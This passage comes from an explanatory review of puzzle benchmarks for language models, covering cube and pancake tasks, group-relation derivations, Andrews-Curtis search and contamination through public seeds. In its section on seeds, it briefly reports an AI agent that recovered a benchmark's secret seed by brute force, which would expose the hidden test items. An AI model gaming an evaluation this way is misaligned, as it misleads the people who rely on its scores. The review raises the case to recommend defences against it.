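| GPT-5 | 75% | 85,869 | 25% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 115,585 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20% | 4 | 30% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 47,446 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 181 | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 69 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 wrote programs that tried tens of thousands of turns, while Grok-4 reasoned its way to a few turns and made them. In the no-code version, a model could only submit a list of turns, look at the resulting cube, and submit more. GPT-5's score fell to 5 out of 20, so most of its success depended on searching with code. Grok-4 hardly searched in either version, and its scores of 4 and 6 out of 20 are too close to show a clear difference.

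In one case study, GPT-5 first had to learn what each turn does to the 54 letters that represent the stickers. It scrambled the cube several times, recorded the stickers before and after a turn, and matched up the places whose colours agreed every time. Once it knew the six permutations, it could search without using the simulator. It ran a beam search that kept the 1,500 positions with the fewest stickers out of place. The first three layers held 12, 114 and 1,068 positions, which are exactly the quarter-turn counts for the cube. This run was on the cube mentioned earlier that was wrongly labelled distance 8. If that cube was one of the five counted at distance 8, the zero reported for that distance is also wrong.

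### Why the far cubes defeated every model

Gao and colleagues attribute the zero scores to failures in long-range planning and in tracking the cube mentally. When the models could use code, though, the simulator tracked the cube for them, and they lacked a good enough program.

Such a program can be short. If the distance is 8, it can list every position within four moves of the scrambled cube and every position within four moves of the solved one. The two lists must share a position, and joining the two routes there gives a solution. This technique, called meet-in-the-middle search, needs only 46,741 positions from each end. Distance 12 needs about 8.2 million from each end, which is slow but possible in Python. Distance 16 needs about 1.4 billion, so it requires a different method.

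These figures assume the program treats a half turn as one move. The simulator accepts only quarter turns, and a model that searches in quarter turns has many more positions to cover. In the worst case, a cube at distance 8 is 16 quarter turns away, and each half of the search covers about 86 million positions. One model wrote a meet-in-the-middle search but failed because it couldn't limit the number of positions.

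Cubes that are far from solved can also be solved without search, by the beginner's method. gpt-oss-120b tried this after the system stopped its searches for running too long. It listed the steps correctly, from the white cross to the last layer, but its map from letters in the string to stickers was wrong. It noticed errors in the map and tried to fix them, then made new ones in a long block of code and got no closer to a solution.

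Gao and colleagues also had the simulator report progress to the models after each turn, as the change in the number of correct stickers, the number of finished faces, or the number of completed steps in the beginner's method. With the sticker count, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 5 of 20 near cubes, up from 1. GPT-5 went from 15 to 17 with the face count but fell to 13 with the sticker count and 10 with the beginner's steps. No model solved a far cube, with or without feedback. A good solution often breaks up finished parts of the cube temporarily, so following these scores can lead a model away from it.

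### Giving the model a solver

In another experiment, the models could call a program based on Kociemba's two-phase method. The model had to reorder the stickers for one version of this tool, while the other version did it automatically.

| Model | Near cubes, own code | Near cubes, model reorders stickers | Far cubes, model reorders stickers | Near and far cubes, tool reorders stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
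| GPT-5 | 75% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 70% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 35% | 85% | 100% |

When a model can use a solver, a cube's distance from the solved state no longer measures difficulty. A model that copies the cube's 54 letters correctly and carries out the solver's moves does as well at distance 20 as at distance 1. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on far cubes than on near ones, although reordering the stickers takes the same work for both. It may have tried to solve some of the near cubes itself instead of using the solver.

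The solver helped much less when the model had to read the cube from pictures. With the easier tool and a picture of the unfolded cube, GPT-5 solved 95 percent of near cubes and 80 percent of far ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 percent of near cubes and no far ones. When each picture showed three faces from one corner, none of the three models solved any cubes with the solver. Without it, GPT-5 solved one of the 20 near cubes.

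### Choosing one turn at a time

Anand and Shareghi removed code entirely and split the solving task into smaller questions, which they gave to Gemini 2.5 Pro and six open-weight models. The easiest question shows a cube one move from solved, as text and as a picture, and asks which of four turns solves it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 96 percent of the time, and the open-weight models scored 18 to 33 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

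For at least one model, choosing a move was harder than reading the cube. GLM-4.5V, one of the open models, correctly copied all nine stickers of the front face from a picture on 96 percent of cubes scrambled three moves deep, compared with 84 percent for Gemini. But it picked the solving turn only 31 percent of the time. To choose well, it had to work out where 20 stickers would go for each available turn.

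The prompts tell the model to think silently and reply with a single letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reasons at length before it replies, hidden from the user. Four of the six open models have no such stage, so they had to find the answer without writing anything down. Under that condition, language models fail even on products of two permutations. The four models' scores may therefore be a poor measure of what they could do if they could write out their reasoning.

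In a harder test, the model starts at distance d and repeatedly picks one of four turns, seeing the new position each time. The test ends at the first turn that doesn't bring the cube closer to solved. The score is the share of the d steps the model got right, counting any steps it didn't reach as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 90 percent at distance 1 to 10 percent as the distance grew. The open models started at 20 to 26 percent and ended at 6 to 9 percent.

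Anand and Shareghi describe this as a collapse in all the models, but for the open ones the fall is about what guessing produces. If one option in four is right, a guesser gets the first step 1/4 of the time, the first two 1/16 of the time, and so on. The expected score is

(1/d) × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ᵈ),

which is 25 percent at distance 1, 11 percent at distance 3 and 7 percent at distance 5. So the open models were guessing at every distance, and had no skill to lose.

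Gemini's accuracy per step must have dropped sharply once a single turn no longer finished the cube, because a model that got each step right 90 percent of the time would still score above 70 percent at distance 5. Gemini also did worse at greater distance when asked whether a given turn would bring the cube closer to solved, leave the distance unchanged or increase it. It was right 79 percent of the time at distance 1 and 62 percent at distance 3. The open models scored between 27 and 41 percent, where guessing gives about 33. At distance 1, a model can see the answer if the turn finishes the cube, but at distance 3 it has to know something about the shape of the Cayley graph, which the cube's faces don't show directly.

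Anand and Shareghi also tested whether models could recover from mistakes. They started cubes at distance 3, waited for the model's first mistake, and then allowed six more turns. Gemini solved 40 percent of these cubes, and the open models solved between 0 and 8 percent. Gemini's figure is weak evidence because its reported confidence interval, 12 to 77 percent, corresponds to 2 cubes out of 5.

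When asked to reconsider their answers, three Qwen models gained 11 to 14 percentage points on the one-move question, while GLM-4.5V lost 15. Anand and Shareghi attribute the losses to overthinking, because the models changed 40 to 78 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones. However, the prompt they print begins by stating that the model's earlier answer was incorrect, which could itself lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

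### Small networks on a small cube

The 2 × 2 × 2 cube has far fewer positions, but it was no easier for untrained language models. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) scrambled the cube with one, two or three random turns. The player makes one turn per reply, up to a limit of 25.

| Player | 1 random turn | 2 random turns | 3 random turns |
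|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the cube | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 28% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by trial and error | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by the small network, then trained by trial and error | 100% | 96% | 90% |

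The small network has about 10,000 parameters and learned the three-turn version in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This version is small enough that the network could come close to memorising the answers, since only 385 positions of this cube lie within three moves of solved if one corner is held still.

The last row shows the more interesting result. Wang and colleagues recorded 4,000 of the small network's games, turned them into written dialogues, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to imitate them. Further training by trial and error then brought the language model's performance up to the small network's. The same language model learned little from trial and error alone, despite using 24 hours of GPU time instead of 9.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models lack practice on such puzzles more than they lack the ability to reason, and that practising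 through a language model is wastefully slow.

After training on three-turn scrambles, the model solved 58 percent of four-turn scrambles and 45 percent of five-turn ones, so it had learned something beyond the positions it practised on. Its success rate still fell steeply as scrambles got longer, and the puzzle's hardest positions are 11 moves from solved.

The comparison with the larger models is uneven because they had no training on the cube, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5. The larger models may also have had little room to reason in writing before choosing a turn. The sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print, for a small Sudoku, limits each reply to 150 words, and the cube prompt may have had the same limit.

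### A study that looks for a collapse

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more difficulty levels. The models had to return a complete solution in a fixed format, and a program checked it by carrying out every step. For the cube, the difficulty level is set by the scramble length.

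All six models solved the cube at levels 1 to 3. Some failed at level 4, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 were among those that still did well, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6. These results are much better than the zeros on Gao and colleagues' far cubes. The models were mostly newer, but the task may also have been easier, because Utsho and colleagues list the "scramble sequence" as the cube's input in the prompt. A model that can see the scramble needs no knowledge of the cube, since it only has to undo the moves in reverse order. If the scramble turns the right face, then the top face, then gives the front face a half turn, the solution is to give the front a half turn, undo the top and undo the right. Reversing a short list is easy, so the failures from level 4 onwards suggest that some models didn't use this method.

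The study's main idea is the collapse threshold, which Utsho and colleagues define as the difficulty level at which accuracy changes fastest. Any score that declines has such a point. A model that scored 100, 90, 70, 55 and 45 percent on five levels would have a threshold at the third, although its accuracy never collapsed. Utsho and colleagues also record results as pass, fail or "collapse", where "collapse" means that the model gave no complete, readable answer within its token limit. Running out of tokens is different from answering incorrectly, and using "collapse" for both unfinished answers and steep falls in accuracy makes them easy to confuse.

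They hypothesize that a model that follows a real procedure should decline gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But they estimate the chance of getting L steps right as pᴸ, the formula used earlier for long products, which implies that a model following a real procedure can also fail abruptly. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of their nine puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length. A solver that follows the right procedure and gets 99.9 percent of moves right would succeed 77 percent of the time with eight disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve, even though its method and accuracy per move stay the same.

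### The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known version of this dispute began in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and the models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles even though they had space for more. Including the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how such models reason.

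Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and other critics raised three objections, which all matter for cubes.

Some of the models didn't have room to write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Output limits don't explain all of the failures, though, since accuracy was already falling at eight to ten disks, where the solution takes only 255 to 1,023 moves.

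A cube's solution is never too long to write out, because 20 moves are always enough, but the working can be. A model could search for a four-move solution in writing by listing the 262 positions within two moves of the scrambled cube and the 262 within two moves of the solved one, which takes about 28,000 stickers. For a six-move solution it would have to list the 3,502 positions within three moves of each, or about 380,000 stickers. A model that searches this way would go from success to failure between distances 4 and 6 only because it ran out of space. A model that knows the beginner's method would not reach this limit, since writing out all 54 stickers after each of 100 turns takes only 5,400 stickers. Each turn moves eight pieces, so the whole solution involves fewer updates than the thousand swaps that several 2026 models tracked without a mistake. Those models may therefore be able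 to solve any cube in writing, but these four studies don't test them.

**Unsolvable instances.** Apple's tests included River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving anyone unprotected with a member of another pair. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple marked the models wrong for not solving it.

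A tester can make the same mistake with cubes. Taking a cube apart and putting it back together at random gives an unsolvable position 11 times out of 12. The optional check in Utsho and colleagues' program counts the stickers of each colour, which doesn't detect this. Scrambling a solved cube avoids the problem, but a move limit can still make the task impossible. For example, if the limit counts a half turn as one move, a model that can make only quarter turns may be unable to solve the cube within it.

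**Answers given as programs.** Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves instead of listing the moves, and reported that they could do this for 15 disks. So the models knew the procedure, and asking for the full list had tested whether they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake.

The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and common in textbooks. A program that solves any cube position needs either a search or a full set of memorised sequences, so writing one is a real test, though of a different skill. GPT-5's code failed on cubes that were far from solved.

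An abrupt fall in accuracy on cubes therefore has several possible causes, and limited search alone can produce one. A program that can examine a million positions, starting with the nearest, solves every cube up to distance 5, about 5 percent at distance 6, and none at distance 7. Gao and colleagues have no cubes between distances 4 and 8, where most of such a fall would happen, so their data can't show whether GPT-5's accuracy dropped suddenly or over several moves.

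### How to report a score

GPT-5 solved 25, 75, 95 or 100 percent of the same 20 near cubes, depending on whether it could run code, call a solver, or call a solver that accepted the stickers in the form given. These percentages measure different things.

| Condition | What the model has to do | What the tester should report |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, one answer | Keep track of the cube in writing and find a route with little search | Reply limit, and how many replies it cut off |
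| Turns with feedback, no code | Choose turns while the simulator keeps track of the cube | Number of turns and rounds allowed |
| Code allowed | Write a search program or code a known method | Time and memory limits, installed packages, and whether the model could download a solver |
| Solver supplied | Read the position, put it in the solver's format and make the moves | Which solver, which format, and whether the tool converts it |

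Internet access can turn the third condition into the fourth, because the model can download a solver such as Kociemba's for free. A tester needs to block such downloads when testing whether the model can write a search program, but should allow them and say so when testing whether it can get a cube solved by any means.

The tester should also run a plain program under the same limits. If a meet-in-the-middle search of a few dozen lines solves every cube at distance 8 within the 30 minutes, a model that scores zero there has failed to write that program. If the search fails too, the time limit may be the cause. Reporting the model's score separately for each distance, counted in the moves the model can make, shows whether the score drops at the distance where such a search would exceed the limits.

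## Can relation length set the difficulty instead?

A test can use a relation as a long word that the solver must recognise as the identity, or as a rule from which the solver must derive other identities. Length is a sensible difficulty setting for recognition, because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake, but it is a poor one for derivation. In August 2025, sixteen language models all failed to prove what follows from two relations of seven letters each, although a correct proof takes four steps.

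### Building words that equal the identity

In a row of four objects, suppose a swaps the first two, b the middle two and c the last two. Each swap is its own inverse, so a word followed by its inverse reads the same in both directions, as in a b c c b a. This word equals the identity, but a solver can see that without moving any objects, by deleting cc, then bb, then aa.

A tester can hide the pattern by inserting conjugated relations. Conjugating a relation means putting a word in front of it and the inverse of that word behind it. The result is still the identity, so it can go anywhere in another word without changing the product. For example:

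1. Start with the relation a b a b a b.
2. Take another relation, a c a c, which holds because a and c move different objects. Conjugate it by b to get b a c a c b.
3. Insert this after the third letter and delete the double b that appears. The result is a b a b a c a c a b.

Starting from 1 2 3 4, the ten swaps give 2134, 2314, 3214, 3124, 1324, 1342, 3142, 3124, 1324 and 1234. The word has no doubled letters and no mirror symmetry, but it still shows part of its construction. It begins with a b a b a, which is five of the six letters of the starting relation and therefore equals b. Replacing those five letters with b gives b c a c a b, and c a c a drops out. A solver that looks for fragments of short relations can finish in two steps.

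For small groups, the tester can avoid these traces by drawing random words and keeping those that equal the identity. With five objects, a long random word equals the identity about once in 120 draws, or once in 60 if it has an even number of swaps. With ten objects, the rate for even words is only one in 1.8 million, but the tester can draw about 2,000 random half-words of equal length and look for two different ones that end at the same arrangement. One of them followed by the inverse of the other is an identity word without a mirror pattern.

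The "no" items should all be even permutations, which blocks the parity shortcut described earlier. But a solver can still follow a single object and answer yes if it returns to its place. Of the 59 non-identity even permutations of five objects, only 11 leave a given object where it was, so this solver scores about 91 percent while ignoring the other four objects.

Changing one letter of an identity word gives a more closely matched "no" item. If the second letter of the example becomes c, the ten swaps end at 4 2 1 3, with three objects out of place. When all the "no" items for five objects have exactly three out of place, a solver that follows only one object scores 80 percent. Asking for the final arrangement removes this shortcut.

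### Deriving one identity from others

The symmetric group on a row of n objects has a standard presentation with neighbour swaps as generators. For four objects it has six relations:

- aa = 1, bb = 1 and cc = 1
- aba = bab and bcb = cbc
- ac = ca

For n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 relations of the same three kinds. A solver can use them to prove, for instance, that abcba = cbabc. Both words exchange the first and last of four objects and leave the middle two alone.

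| Word | Rule used to reach it |
|---|---|
| abcba | start |
| acbca | bcb = cbc, on letters 2 to 4 |
| cabca | ac = ca, on letters 1 and 2 |
| cabac | ac = ca, on letters 4 and 5 |
| cbabc | aba = bab, on letters 2 to 4 |

The derivation applies rules four times, and no derivation applies them fewer times, even if deleting or inserting doubled letters is not counted. Mathematicians call this minimum the area of the identity, and it can differ between identities of the same length. Written as one word, abcba cbabc has ten letters, like the word built above from inserted relations, but the earlier word needs only two rule applications. A solver that tracks the objects makes ten updates for either word.

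The number of rule uses needed can also grow much faster than the length. Reversing a row of ten objects takes 45 swaps of neighbors, one for each pair of objects. Two 45-swap words for this reversal can swap the pairs in opposite orders. Each use of a rule like aba = bab reverses the order of the swaps within one group of three objects, and each use of a rule like ac = ca reverses the order of two swaps that share no object. There are 120 groups of three objects and 630 ways to choose two pairs that share no object, so turning one word into the other without lengthening it takes at least 750 rule uses.

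A tester can generate items by applying k random rules to a word and asking for a derivation from the original word to the final one. As with a scramble, k is only an upper limit on the number of rule applications needed. For small cases, a program can find the exact minimum by breadth-first search over words. There are 16 shortest words that reverse a row of four objects, 768 for five objects and 292,864 for six.

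These derivations are fairly easy because, with this presentation, a solver can reduce any word that equals the identity to the empty word without ever making it longer, as Jacques Tits proved in 1969. Most presentations lack this property, and much of the difficulty in the rest of this section comes from having to go through longer words to reach shorter ones.

### What a checker can confirm

A checker can verify a derivation, however the solver found it, if each line gives the new word, the rule and the position. For each step, it only has to find one side of the rule at that position, replace it with the other side and compare the result with the next line.

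Carreras (2026), in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier*, uses this arrangement for much harder problems. Each certificate file contains a starting point, a target and a list of moves. A small program replays every move in under a second, without relying on the search that produced the certificate. Carreras wrote the checker before starting the search and tested it on deliberately corrupted files. This precaution is also useful when grading derivations by language models.

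A tester also needs to know that the rules given are enough. Todd-Coxeter coset enumeration (1936) can often settle this by building the Cayley graph from the relations alone. For three pancakes, with the flips r2 and r3, it starts at point 1 and names new points as it applies the flips. r2 leads from 1 to 2, r3 from 1 to 3, r3 from 2 to 4, r2 from 3 to 5 and r2 from 4 to 6. By the relation (r2 r3)³ = 1, six alternating flips from point 1 must lead back to it. The first three flips lead through 2 and 4 to 6, and the last three must return through 5 and 3, so r3 has to join 6 to 5. Every point now has both its flips, and the table closes with six points, one for each stack. Without the long relation, the program would keep naming new points forever.

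A closed table shows how many elements the group has. It also shows whether any two words are equal, which they are exactly when they lead from point 1 to the same point. It doesn't directly give a derivation that a grader could follow. A table that hasn't closed proves nothing, because no general method can predict how many points a presentation will need.

### Yu Tsumura's 554th problem

The mathematician Yu Tsumura runs a website of exercises. Number 554 gives a group with generators x and y and two relations,

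xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y,

and asks for a proof that the group is trivial, meaning that x and y both equal the identity. One proof goes as follows:

1. The first relation lets x move past y² if it turns it into y³. Moving three x's past y⁸, one after another, turns it into y¹², y¹⁸ and y²⁷, so x³y⁸ = y²⁷x³.
2. By the second relation, x³ = yx²y⁻¹. Therefore x³y⁸ = yx²y⁸y⁻¹ = y·y¹⁸x²·y⁻¹ = y¹⁸x³.
3. Comparing the two results gives y²⁷ = y¹⁸, so y⁹ = 1.
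4. Moving two x's past y⁴ gives x²y⁴ = y⁹x² = x², so y⁴ = 1. Then y = y⁹(y⁴)⁻² = 1, the second relation becomes x² = x³, and x = 1.

The relations have 14 letters in all, but the proof passes through y²⁷x³, which has 30. If a solver can reuse results it has already derived, proving y = 1 takes 36 uses of the relations, 31 to reach y⁹ = 1 and five more to reach y⁴ = 1. If it has to derive both results afresh each time it needs them, the proof takes 103 uses.

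In *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, Frieder and Hart (2025) gave the exercise to 16 models, including OpenAI's o3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4. Each model had one attempt, and none produced a valid proof. This result is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 19 percent. The solution had been online since 2017, and 60 visitors to Tsumura's site reported solving the problem.

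Frieder and Hart guess that the difficulty comes from a deep search through derived identities, during which a model makes an algebra mistake or stops too early. Their list of errors only partly supports this. Five models made algebra errors, six made unjustified claims, and three used theorems that didn't apply. OpenAI's o3, for example, assumed that conjugating any power of y by x gives another power of y, which the first relation guarantees only for even powers. Many of the models seem to have tried a theoretical shortcut instead of working through the symbols.

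Maltsev (2025), in *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence*, reports a similar error by DeepSeek R1. The model wrongly concluded that xyx⁻¹ = y³ from (xyx⁻¹)² = y³. Maltsev then had it write out a conference of twelve imaginary mathematicians who criticised one another's steps. The model reached a correct proof after 181 speaking turns and three rounds of review. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conference, because the model also wrote far more text, a human moderator tracked errors and chose what to ask next, and the prompt listed the kinds of mistake to avoid.

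A 2026 follow-up, *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, examines the output of 31 models from 2025 and 2026 and reports that none solves the problem "stably", which leaves room for occasional successes. It also reports flaws in the original public proof. The problem came from a search through more than 300 group theory problems, few of which produced similar failures across models. The result therefore shows that a model can have an unexpected gap, but not that models generally fail at derivations of this size. The follow-up predates Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models that tracked a thousand swaps in November 2026, and its results don't carry over to them.

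### When using a relation changes it

Replacing x and y by their inverses turns Tsumura's two relations into x⁻¹y²x = y³ and y⁻¹x²y = x³, which Carreras calls a classical candidate for disproving the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, a famous open problem.

James Andrews and Morton Curtis proposed the conjecture in 1965. It concerns balanced presentations of the trivial group, which have as many relations as generators. Each relation can be written as a word that equals the identity, called a relator. A player may invert a relator, multiply it by another one, or conjugate it by a generator. The conjecture is that these moves can always reduce the relators to the generators. For example, the relators x²y and xy can be reduced to x and y. Multiplying x²y by the inverse of xy gives x, multiplying xy by the inverse of x gives xyx⁻¹, and conjugating that gives y.

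In Tsumura's exercise, a solver can use each relation as often as necessary, but in the Andrews-Curtis game every move replaces a relator, so the player never has more than two to work with. Under this restriction, the four-step exercise becomes a problem that nobody has solved.

The best-known unsolved case of the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, AK(3), has the relations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy, and its relators have 13 letters in total. Miasnikov and Myasnikov proved the conjecture for two generators and up to 12 letters in *Balanced presentations of the trivial group on two generators*. Fagan and McCammond (2026) report in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples* that every presentation with 13 letters reduces either to the generators or to AK(3). In November 2026 they described the conjecture as "wide open, likely to be false".

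### How long the solutions get

*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues, 2024) reports search results for 1,190 presentations from the Miller-Schupp family, whose relations are x⁻¹yⁿx = yⁿ⁺¹ and x = w for some word w. Breadth-first search solved 278 of them while examining at most a million presentations. A greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation found so far, solved 533. The longest solution had 344 moves.

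Bridson (2015), in *The complexity of balanced presentations and the Andrews-Curtis conjecture*, proved that some fairly small presentations with four or more generators need so many moves that writing out a solution is physically impossible. As Shehper and colleagues explain, the lower bound is a tower of powers of 2 whose height grows with the logarithm of the presentation's length. For 13 letters the formula would give 65,536 moves. The theorem does not cover AK(3), but it means that the failure of every search so far is only weak evidence that AK(3) has no solution.

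Length predicts difficulty poorly even among presentations that look alike. Shehper and colleagues found a 17-letter presentation that a trained program solved, while another that differs by a single letter is equivalent to AK(3).

In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) repeated the greedy search with larger moves that insert one relator into the other wherever at least one letter cancels. It solved 604 of the 1,190 presentations after examining at most 10,000 presentations each, and 36 more within a million. Raising the limit to ten million solved no more, leaving 550 unsolved. A neural network trained by trial and error solved up to 610, often with shorter solutions. Most of the presentations were therefore either easy to solve or not solved at all, with few in between.

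Scrambling doesn't fill this gap, though it would fill a similar one on a cube. Random moves starting from the bare generators produce long presentations, but a greedy search shortens them again. Scrambling AK(3) gives presentations that the search reduces back to AK(3).

How much the relators must grow before they can shrink may be a better guide to difficulty. Carreras measured this for three presentations with 14 letters, using the same insertion moves. Any route from one of them to AK(3) must pass through a presentation with at least 19 letters, and a route that never exceeds 19 exists. For the other two, including the inverted form of Tsumura's relations, any such route must reach at least 27 letters. The search that established this went through about 13.5 million presentations, so the measure takes a lot of computation. It also depends on the choice of moves and does not show whether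 a route exists.

Fagan and colleagues instead make harder items out of solved ones. They replace a generator throughout a presentation, for example x with xy. The new presentation is still solvable and has a known solution, but the relators in that solution often have to grow first. On 200 solved presentations, a program trained to choose the replacements made many too hard for the greedy search to solve within its limit of 10,000, and did so more effectively than random replacements. They used this method to build 1,136,154 presentations with at most 30 letters each, all solvable by construction.

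## Do these tasks resist contamination?

Generating new items protects a test only against models that have already seen its items. It does not remove the advantage of a model that has practised on other items from the same generator or learned a method that solves them all.

| What the model met in training | Example with pancakes | What takes the advantage away |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | The stack 4 6 2 5 1 3 with its seven-flip solution | A new stack from a large enough supply |
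| The template | Thousands of prompts of the form "sort this stack by flips" | New names and notation, in part |
| The method | An explanation of the largest-first method | A new set of moves for which the method fails |

Using a known method isn't cheating, since a person who has learned the largest-first method can sort pancakes. A high score is misleading only to readers who take it as evidence that the solver worked out the method during the test.

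### Counting the possible items

Ten pancakes have 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. A table with one byte for each stack's distance would take 3.6 megabytes, so a model could in principle store every answer. Sixteen pancakes have about 2.1 × 10¹³ arrangements, and a similar table would need 21 terabytes.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million random pancake stacks. If each stack has ten pancakes, a new random stack has a 24 percent chance of being one of them. With sixteen pancakes, the chance is about one in 21 million.

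A tester has to do this count for each difficulty level, because the easy levels contain few positions. Sixteen pancakes have at most 15 × 14³ = 41,160 stacks at distance 4, and the Rubik's Cube has 43,239 positions at that distance. A million random four-move scrambles without wasted turns would almost certainly include all of the cube positions. At distance 10, the cube has 2.3 × 10¹¹ positions, and a million training examples would cover about four in every million of them.

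Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, make a similar argument for 44 generated tasks, from sums to sudoku. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and random seed, while a training corpus holds fewer than 10¹² examples. They conclude that a given item has less than a one in a thousand chance of being in the corpus. But this calculation counts the ways to run the generator, and different runs can produce the same puzzle. A generator for three pancakes can produce only six puzzles, however many seeds it accepts. To be sure that test items are new, a tester has to compare the puzzles as well as the seeds.

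### Public and private seeds

A seed is a starting number that determines all of a generator's random choices. The same program with the same seed and settings produces the same items, so other researchers can repeat an experiment. Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 in all their experiments, as did Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of generated algebra problems. But anyone who runs either generator with that seed and the published settings can also get the test items and their answers, even if the generator could have made many others.

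A secret seed must also be hard to guess. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an AI agent that recovered a seed by trying about 200,000 candidates, and recommends drawing seeds from a cryptographic source to prevent this kind of search.

A tester can publish the generator and keep only the seed private. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) does this for problems about electricity grids. Outsiders can read how the hidden cases are generated without seeing any of them. The operators publish only summary scores, because a submitted solution would reveal the answer to its case.

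*TeamBench* (2026), a test of cooperating AI agents, publishes seeds 0 to 2 and reserves seeds 5 and above for its leaderboard. Its generators are public, though, and produce identical files from a given seed on every machine. If the leaderboard uses small seeds, anyone can generate its tasks by trying 5, 6, 7 and so on.

With a private seed, outsiders have to trust that the tester didn't try many seeds and choose one that favours a particular model. A hash function reduces this problem. It turns a text into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The tester draws a long random seed and publishes its fingerprint before the developers submit their models. After the test, the tester publishes the seed, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and regenerate the items. The seed has to be long, since anyone could find a number below a million by computing a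 million fingerprints. Each round also needs a new seed, because once a seed is public, its items become a fixed test.

### Practice on similar items

New seeds don't remove the benefit of training on similar problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured this benefit by training the open model Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had never seen. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half.

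Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same, but these comparisons were weak because the model was already near chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded MuSR items into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the rate in real training data. This still raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points.

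They also found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's test items word for word in data Olmo 3's developers had used for training. The developers have since corrected this.

A model that has trained on a million pancake stacks may do better on an unseen stack of sixteen pancakes because it has learned what the prompts look like, which end of the list is the top, and what form the answer should take.

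### Renaming a puzzle

A tester can hide the template by renaming its parts. In the three-pancake puzzle, for example, the top, middle and bottom places could become boxes C, A and B, and pancakes 1, 2 and 3 could become a key, a lamp and a cup. The flip r2 becomes a move called "dax", which swaps the contents of A and C, and r3 becomes "wug", which swaps the contents of B and C.

The stack 1 3 2 is now a cup in A, a lamp in B and a key in C, and the goal is to swap the cup and the lamp. The shortest solutions are dax wug dax and wug dax wug, which were r2 r3 r2 and r3 r2 r3 before.

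This works for every permutation group. If s is the permutation that takes each old place name to its new one, the move m becomes s⁻¹ m s, and the product of two renamed moves is

(s⁻¹ m s)(s⁻¹ k s) = s⁻¹ m k s,

which is the renamed product. Every word keeps its meaning, so every distance, every relation and the number of shortest solutions stay exactly the same.

Renaming the places can still make the prompt harder to read. "Flip the top eight" is a short instruction, but if the places have names without an order, the same flip becomes a list of four swaps. The largest-first method also depends on the order of the places, so a solver would have to rediscover that order. A tester can avoid these effects by renaming only the pancakes and the moves.

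### What disguises do to scores

Other kinds of puzzle are harder to disguise. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. They exchanged letters throughout each problem, but experts had to write the exchange rules separately for each one. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in one suffix depends on the vowel before it, and a careless exchange would destroy the pattern students are meant to find.

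The best models scored about 59 percent on the original problems and at most 48 percent on the disguised ones. To test whether models had memorised the answers, Khouja and colleagues used five problems that were not yet online. Disguising these problems lowered scores by a similar amount, which suggests that models were also drawing on their knowledge of the languages. Scores on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one fell by 59 points.

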